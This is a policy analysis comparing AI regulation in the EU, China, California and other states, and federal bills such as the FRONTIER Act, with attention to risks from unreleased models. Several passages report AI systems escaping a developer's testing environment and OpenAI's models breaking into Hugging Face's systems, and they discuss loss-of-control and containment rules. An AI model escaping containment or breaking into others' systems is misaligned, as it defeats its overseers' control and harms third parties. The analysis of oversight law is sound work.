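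SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of companies. Colorado's law may apply to any landlord, bank or employer that uses scoring software. An attorney general could not inspect that many organisations, so enforcement will depend heavily on complaints.

Frontier developers are few, but they have a stronger temptation than employers to skip a required step. A developer that skips a month of safety tests could beat a rival to market, while an employer who skips a notice saves some time and perhaps avoids an awkward question.

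Discrimination by software happens when someone uses the software, so a rule on use can address it. SB 1047 accounted for harm that could occur before a model's release, and its definition of a safety incident included the theft or escape of a model's weights.

It is reasonable to wait for a complaint before acting on a loan decision, because the bank can reconsider it and pay compensation, but nobody could reverse the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

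## The European Union's AI Act and China's rules for public AI services

Like the Texas bill, the European Union's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, and like California's, it puts duties on the companies that build the largest models. These duties were a late addition. China mainly regulates AI when a company offers it to the public.

### Banned practices and high-risk uses

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It follows the pattern of EU product safety law, which leaves manufacturers free to design what they like but sets conditions for selling it. Most of the Act's duties begin when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service.

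Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans selling or using AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, exploits their age, disability or poverty, or gives them a social score that leads to unfair treatment. It also bans using AI to predict crimes from someone's personality alone, scrape faces from the internet to build databases, or read emotions at work or school. Police may use live face recognition in public only in exceptional cases.

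*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* points out that a company may still build any of these systems internally. Selling a banned system is itself a breach, and regulators do not generally have to wait for a victim, so the commentary is too harsh to say that the bans take effect only once harm has become measurable.

The Act sets conditions on high-risk uses, which include AI in hiring, education, border control and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys. The provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a system and puts its name on it) must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and train the system on data of adequate quality. A provider whose system falls in one of the listed areas can exempt itself if it thinks the system poses no significant risk, documents its reasoning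 and registers the system.

### The exemptions for research and defence

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for research, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. One covers AI built and used only for scientific research and development. The other covers any research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. The second exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, such as trying out a hiring tool on actual applicants.

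The Act also excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European version of the dispute over Claude Gov would therefore fall outside it. If a company also sells the same system for civilian use, that use has to comply.

### Why general-purpose models did not fit

The original proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the purpose their provider intended. This works for a program that ranks job applicants, but the provider of a large language model has no single use in mind. If lawmakers had treated any model that someone might use for hiring as high-risk, the high-risk rules would have covered nearly all large language models. Regulating only the employer would have put the duties on someone who could not examine how the developer trained the model.

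ChatGPT made this problem urgent when it appeared in November 2022, while the proposal was still under negotiation. France, Germany and Italy argued in late 2023 that codes of conduct would be enough for the underlying models. The final Act instead sets separate binding rules for those models.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

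The AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate an equally capable model trained with less computation.

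This power should make the threshold less brittle than California's, which had no such alternative. But Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a small office a clear way to decide which models to look at.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers four main dangers: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

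### Duties that reach back into training

Several of these duties begin before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. It would also struggle to summarise its training data afterwards without having kept track of the data during development.

The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk goes furthest. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that it covers a model's whole life, including its development. Signatories of the code promise to continue development only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. This could in principle stop a training run, but the company makes the first judgement about its own project, and it has a financial reason to continue because it has already paid for the computers.

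These duties fit poorly with the exemption for development. The most natural reading is that a company planning to release its model must meet them during development, while one that never releases or uses its model has no such duties. A rule that covers development only when a release follows will not cover an accident in a project that the company later abandons.

### Whether the Act covers internal use

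Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act applies to models that a developer uses only internally. A company can put an AI *system* into service by supplying it "for own use in the Union", which seems to include use in its own offices. But the Act applies to general-purpose *models* only once they are on the market, and it excludes models used for research or prototyping before then.

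The preamble partly closes this gap. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal work is exempt if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds a third condition, that the model has no systemic risk. On that reading, a frontier developer could not use the exemption. But a preamble only helps to interpret a law, so a court could still decide that the articles themselves don't go this far.

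The scope of the exemption for science is more debatable. Pistillo decides what counts as scientific by borrowing from EU chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research that serves a product. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw in order to study the flaw would be science. Using a model to make the developer's chips run more efficiently would be product research, so the Act would cover it. This distinction is sensible for clear cases, but a method that researchers discover out of curiosity may end up in the next product. Scale is also an unreliable test, since some pure science, such as particle physics, is enormous.

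Geography limits the Act further. Even on Pistillo's broader readings, the Act applies only if the system or its output is used in the EU, or the organisation using it is there. It probably wouldn't cover an American developer that ran a model only in its American offices and kept the results there. This period of internal use can be long, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public.

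### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for products. Technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, so companies would have had to comply with rules that nobody had fully explained.

| Rules | Start date |
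|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
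| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 |

The rules on high-risk uses will take effect more than two years after the rules on models, even though the rules on models were added to the bill last. This is partly because the Commission can deal directly with a small number of model providers, whereas the high-risk rules need authorities in 27 countries and standards for many industries. Colorado's law on automated decisions had similar delays.

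The postponement also means that a high-risk system on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. For example, a company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design under the old conditions. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

In its two new bans, only days old, the EU treats developing a capability separately from releasing it. According to the regulation's preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to make images. A provider breaks the law if it releases a system meant for the forbidden material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break it only if they try to make such material. Legislators could write a similar rule for biology, allowing a company to train a capable model but to release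 it only with adequate protections. However, the image ban does not count outputs that require "significant technical modification", so an equivalent rule in biology might excuse a developer whose published weights become dangerous after further training.

The omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees models, more control over systems, such as chatbots, that a provider builds on its own model. The office can demand access, inspect premises in the EU, order changes, and charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it resists. It must publish its final decisions.

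No fine under the Act is publicly known so far, and the power to fine model providers is only four months old. In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is too early to judge whether the model rules deter anyone, but they have at least given officials a reason to talk regularly to the main developers.

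### China's measures for public services

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there, regardless of how powerful the model is.

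A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Almost any popular chatbot meets this description. In practice, filing works much like applying for a licence, because officials review the application and can ask for changes before the service launches.

A 2024 technical standard sets out what companies have to test. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

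These rules also cover training. Providers must get their data lawfully, respect copyright and obtain consent to use personal information. Under the standard, they should not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. An April 2023 draft of the measures would have required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which no developer of a large model could do. The final text instead requires them to take effective steps to improve the data.

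The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by late 2025. It separately counts simpler apps that run on a model someone else has registered. The growth suggests the system has not kept companies out of the market, though it provides little evidence about how safe the models are. Much of the testing concerns what a chatbot says about politics.

China took narrower steps in 2025 instead of passing the comprehensive AI law that Caputo had thought possible that January. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. In November a national standard replaced the 2024 technical document, and in December the regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening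 the monitoring of AI risks, but it does not require anyone to get permission for a training run.

The Chinese government's safety framework of September 2025 covers dangers beyond speech. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of biological and other weapons, and that people could lose control of it. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

### A dangerous model that nobody releases

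If a company trains a model that can explain how to make a virus more contagious but never releases the model, the rules that apply depend on what the company does with it.

| What the company does | EU AI Act | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests the model, then stores it | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| Lets staff in its own country use it to develop drugs | Probably applies if the model is general-purpose with systemic risk | Do not apply |
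| Builds and uses it purely for science | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| Supplies it only to an army | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| Offers it to the public | Applies, with safety duties if the model has systemic risk | Apply, with assessment and filing before launch |

The EU's law is broader than China's rules, but it does better in only one row of the table, and even that depends on the disputed reading of internal use. The Act would not require a company that stored the model to protect it from theft, although theft may be the most likely way for such a model to hurt someone.

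The most worrying biological tools could face fewer duties under the AI Act than a chatbot, even after release. A program that designs proteins or viral genomes but does not produce ordinary language probably isn't a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, and it would be high-risk only if it served one of the uses the Act lists.

China's 2023 measures on ethics reviews in science may also apply to the stored model. They require an organisation doing AI research in sensitive areas to set up an ethics committee and have it review the work. Outside experts must also review some projects, including systems that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous systems that could endanger people. The list does not name biology models, so the company's own committee might be the only check. This protection is weak, but it applies during development, whether or not the company releases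 the model.

Other laws help only in limited ways. China and every EU country belong to the Biological Weapons Convention and must forbid their citizens to make biological weapons. A company that trained the model for vaccine development would not break that rule, because its purpose would be peaceful. Laboratory safety laws would apply if its staff made the virus, but not if they only asked the model about it.

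### The five questions for rules on release

A public launch is hard to hide, so regulators can usually tell when a company has released a model without notifying them or put a chatbot online without registering it. It is much harder to detect that a company skipped a risk assessment during training. The EU's AI Office can ask for documents, but it can only enter premises in the EU, and most frontier developers do their main work in the United States or China.

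Few companies train general-purpose models using more than 10^25 operations, and the AI Office can know all of them. China's regulator deals with several hundred services. The EU's high-risk rules will apply to a far larger number of software makers, banks, schools and employers.

A provider that breaks the EU's model rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that expects a few months' lead to be worth more than the fine might take the risk. In China, an unregistered service can lose access to Chinese customers altogether, which is probably a stronger sanction for a company that depends on them. Neither penalty affects a company that wants the model only for itself and stays outside the rules.

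Both sets of rules are weakest when a model causes harm before its release, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The EU's exemption for testing excludes trials in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape does not easily count as such a trial. China's measures would not have applied, since OpenAI was not offering the models to the Chinese public.

Regulators in the EU and China can order a company to change or withdraw a service that runs on the company's own servers. The EU's AI Office can also have a product recalled, a power EU officials have long used for unsafe toys. If a model's weights have been published, a recall could remove the official download but not the copies people already have.

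## The FRONTIER Act and the division between federal and state rules

In Washington, the debate over whether to regulate AI when companies build it or when people use it has become a debate over whether the federal government or the states should act. The Trump administration wants federal law to override state rules on AI development, which is called preemption, while leaving states some control over use. If Congress preempts state rules on development without passing adequate federal ones, development will be largely unregulated.

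### The White House recommendations

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), published on 20 March, asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It argued that states should not regulate AI development, because development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy. It also argued that states should not penalise a developer when someone else breaks the law with its model. For example, a state could prosecute someone who used a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, but not the chatbot's maker.

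The White House would let states keep their general laws against fraud and their laws protecting children and consumers. States could also still decide where data centres go and how their own police and schools use AI. But they should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, which would limit state rules on use as well. For example, a landlord may lawfully choose tenants without software, so he could argue that Colorado's notice rules for scoring software unduly burden his use of AI.

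It also advised Congress against creating a new federal body to make AI rules, preferring existing agencies and industry standards. No existing agency had general authority over the training of frontier models, so a Congress that followed both pieces of advice would have left training mostly unregulated.

### From the June drafts to the FRONTIER Act

In June, OpenAI proposed a different bargain, "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption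 of state laws*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft adopted many of the three states' safety provisions.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). One sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed out that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The new bill overrides only state laws on catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, supported this change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the bill sets no end date, so the narrower override would remain in force unless Congress repealed it.

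### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure SB 1047 used. The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning. The bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

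| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
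| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its precautions continuously |

The tiers combine model-based and entity-based regulation, but the bill still has some of the problems of a computation threshold. Even the largest company's framework needs to cover only models above 10^26 operations, so it could exclude a small, capable reasoning model like o1-mini. The regulator may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate such a model.

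The revenue test creates another gap. A company could spend $20 billion on research, keep its models to itself and earn less than $50 million. It would stay in the bottom tier, where its main duty before release is to report incidents.

The auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. Verifiers would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. A new under secretary of commerce would license verifiers, check their independence from the industry, and revoke the licence of any verifier that approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected. The threat of revocation matters because each developer would choose its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient.

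Verifiers would apply a loose standard, under which precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Taken literally, this would allow a model expected to save a million lives even if it had a 1% chance of killing 50 million people, because the expected loss is 500,000 lives. Nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well. The developer must also answer the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill leaves later regulations to determine when the developer has to follow them.

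### The definition of catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of three things:

- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
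- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The bill covers risks from developing or storing a model as well as from releasing or using it. This includes some dangers that the EU's AI Act misses, such as the theft of a model that a company has trained but not released. A lawyer could dispute that the bill covers unreleased models, because it defines a foundation model as one "made available or used" in commerce.

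The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. If swindlers used a model to take $1,000 from each of two million people in separate frauds, the $2 billion in losses probably would not count. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so it would mostly not cover the Pentagon's use of AI weapons. The bill covers only models designed for general use, so it would not apply to specialised biology models.

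### The emergency power

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A partial order could, for example, bar certain customers or require a particular safeguard.

Unless the danger was too urgent, the secretary would give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. Suppose a company receives a provisional order on 1 March. It has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses by 15 April. Before then the secretary can issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and could run until mid-July. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. A company that disobeys could pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks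 an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, unless a company made a constitutional claim. A mistaken order could therefore keep a product off the market for six weeks. Courts could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is a lenient test for the government.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the June order that took Anthropic's newest models offline. But an official who cited some other reason, such as espionage, could argue that the procedure did not apply.

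### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed Reuters' account of it in September, when no text was public. The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Negotiators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests. If the final text covered only release, the government could not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

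Anthropic wrote its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. It uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. But to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

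Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, presents the critics' case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

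Hashim also finds that Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, with good provisions on company security and others that address containment failures and the automation of AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. In November, Dario Amodei called for government power to block risky training.

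Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved after that order and its own dispute with the Pentagon. A government that can halt a model within hours could use that power against a company it dislikes. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic's fear of this outweighed its desire for the government to be able to enforce rules against everyone.

Anthropic's worry is fair, but its solution is too slow for a risk that is by definition imminent. The department would have to build a detailed case before it could stop anything, while the company held most of the evidence. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite fault, because it keeps most disputes away from judges for up to 45 days. An order that took effect immediately and went before a judge within a week or two would address both problems and be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

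### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

While Congress debated, three states set their own rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. It defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds that the federal bill later used. It also protects employees who report dangers (Center Forward, 2026).

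*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence, which the state can use to check their claims and learn what stronger rules should contain. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

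New York passed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It originally differed from SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties, but an amendment signed in March 2026 closely aligned the two, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which adds yearly independent audits for large developers, as KPMG explains. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

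On catastrophic risk the states have mostly copied one another, which weakens the usual argument for preemption, that companies would face fifty conflicting laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that the three state laws could become a national standard in practice, because developers may find it easiest to follow the strictest common version everywhere. A federal law would still help people in the other 47 states, whose officials receive no incident reports, and it would add verifiers and an emergency power that California's law lacks. The biggest drawback of preemption may be that states could no longer pass stronger laws.

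### What the FRONTIER Act would override

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and reports of safety incidents. States would keep general laws that do not target AI developers, laws protecting minors, rules on their own use of AI, and rules on how others use or deploy it. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue companies for violating most of the federal duties.

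The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. But the word "new" is open to dispute, because California could argue that duties already in force are not new. A court would probably consider the sponsors' summary, though the text of a law carries more weight.

The FRONTIER Act might leave some strict state laws in place. A state that required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties, as SB 1047 would have done, would not be regulating disclosure, audits or incident reports. On a literal reading, the Act would therefore override California's fairly mild transparency law but permit a tougher law on conduct. Anthropic's draft would rule out at least one tough state measure, because it stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

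Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the bill's lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since they concern what employees disclose rather than what the developer does. That would not help employees in states without such a law, though insiders are best placed to reveal breaches such as a falsified risk assessment.

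The ban on state incident reporting may also be broader than the federal duty that replaces it. The ban refers to incidents involving "an AI model" and sets no minimum model size. The developer of a small model for designing proteins would have no federal duty to report an accident, and a state might be unable to require a report.

### A test before hospitals use a model

States already regulate companies that use AI in important health care decisions, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes. If a state requires a diagnostic model to be tested before hospitals rely on it, that requirement could count as a rule on development or on use, depending on how the legislature writes it.

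| State rule | White House recommendations | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital must test the model on its own patients' records before using it | Probably allowed, unless the burden is "undue" | Allowed |
| The developer must test for diagnostic errors before selling to hospitals | Probably overridden | Probably allowed |
| The developer must publish tests of weapons-related abilities before selling to hospitals | Overridden | Overridden |
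| State-run hospitals may buy only models that have passed a test | Allowed | Allowed |

The first rule applies to the deployer, so it is clearly a rule on use. It is also the least efficient of the four, because every hospital would have to repeat much the same work. A small hospital might also lack the patients and staff to do it well. Local testing still has some value, because a model that works in a city teaching hospital may do badly on a rural clinic's patients.

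The second rule would have the same purpose, but it would require the developer to act before release. The FRONTIER Act protects state rules on deployers only if they impose no substantive duties on developers, and this rule would impose one. It would probably survive anyway, because the Act overrides state rules only on catastrophic risk, and a misread scan harms one patient at a time. Under the White House approach or the June draft's broader wording, a court would first have to decide whether testing a finished product is part of developing it.

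A hospital that trained a model on its own records would become a developer under the bill, even if nobody else used the model. A state could still require the hospital to test the model for diagnostic errors, but could no longer require it to report every safety incident involving the model.

The FRONTIER Act handles this example better than the White House's approach because it divides authority by the danger a rule addresses as well as by whom the rule binds. The states, which already license doctors and hospitals, keep authority over ordinary medical mistakes, and the federal government handles mass-casualty risks. The third rule shows the drawback of this division, since a state that thought the federal tests too weak could not require better ones, even as a condition of selling to its hospitals.

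### Prospects in Congress

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containment after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. As introduced, the bill would have required OpenAI to report that incident as a loss of control. The emergency power would probably not have applied, because the break-in fell far short of the threshold for a catastrophe. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

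Agreement looked distant that month, partly because President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto such a standard. Until a bill passes, the three state laws remain the main binding American rules written for frontier developers.

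### The five questions for federal and state rules

Outsiders could see whether a developer had published its framework, but not whether the framework matched what happened inside the company. Auditors and verifiers would have the access needed to check this. The large tier has no verifier, so the government would depend mostly on the developer's own summaries to learn about risky internal use.

The federal duties would bind a handful of companies. States would deal with everyone else, with fewer specialists than the federal government could hire.

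The bill's ordinary fine of up to $1 million a day might not deter a company in the top tier, which spends at least $9 million a day on average on AI development. The penalties for defying an emergency order are more serious, since executives could go to prison.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting duties and emergency power both cover internal use, so the Act deals directly with harm that occurs before a model is released. This is its biggest advantage over a law that covers only release, but the emergency power applies only when a catastrophe is near, and regulators might learn of the danger too late.

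An emergency order would also cover altered versions of a model and later models that the company trained on the original model's outputs. It would not bind people unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights.

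## Rules for AI models before they are released

The FRONTIER Act would let officials restrict a model before its release, but Congress has not passed it. Late in 2026, models unavailable to customers found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet. An outside evaluator found that AI was probably speeding up AI development. Rules on release and outside use could do little about either development.

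### Findings about encryption

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved replacements called post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker has to find, roughly, an unusually short route between two grid points, using a description of the grid that hides such routes.

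On 30 November Anthropic published four papers presenting results about lattices found by an unreleased Claude model. Three of them support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack on certain lattices with extra structure. The attack would run in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n, but far more slowly than 2^n. If n is 1,024, n^3 is about a billion steps, n^(log₂ n), a typical quasi-polynomial figure, is a number with 31 digits, and 2^n is a number with 309 digits.

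The attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind the two standards, as Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its initial assessment that the attack breaks neither standard. It expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December NIST announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

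In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed a separate and more sensitive set of findings. Researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

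The government's warnings were harder to interpret. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced the discoveries and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA described "a significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information secret, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them once it can break the encryption, so a weakness that poses no immediate threat may still expose information that must stay secret for years.

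VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies had been discussing their progress privately with the Trump administration since the summer.

### The NSA's request for a pause

The administration asked the companies to pause this research. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. They said Google's cryptography research practically stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. If so, the lattice papers Anthropic published at the end of November probably describe work done before the pause.

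In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause but cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, including those used internally, so that the models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

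The NSA is considering more permanent rules. It might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, ask to see important findings first, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

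Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of the sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Clearances would also exclude many of the foreign experts American companies employ.

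Soghoian's objection is strongest against stopping the research altogether. Keeping a discovered method secret can still give defenders time, because a rival has to find it independently. But 90 days would not be enough for most organisations to replace their encryption, since two of the world's richest software companies expect to need until the first half of 2027. Defenders also learn less about which other systems are weak while the research is paused.

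### Which rules would have applied

No rule on release would have covered these discoveries, because the companies had not released the models. Laws against hacking did not apply either, since nobody broke into anything. The EU exempts testing before release, a description that closely fits this work, and China's measures cover only services offered to the public in China. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a new mathematical result is hard to classify as one. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power probably would not have applied, because it requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

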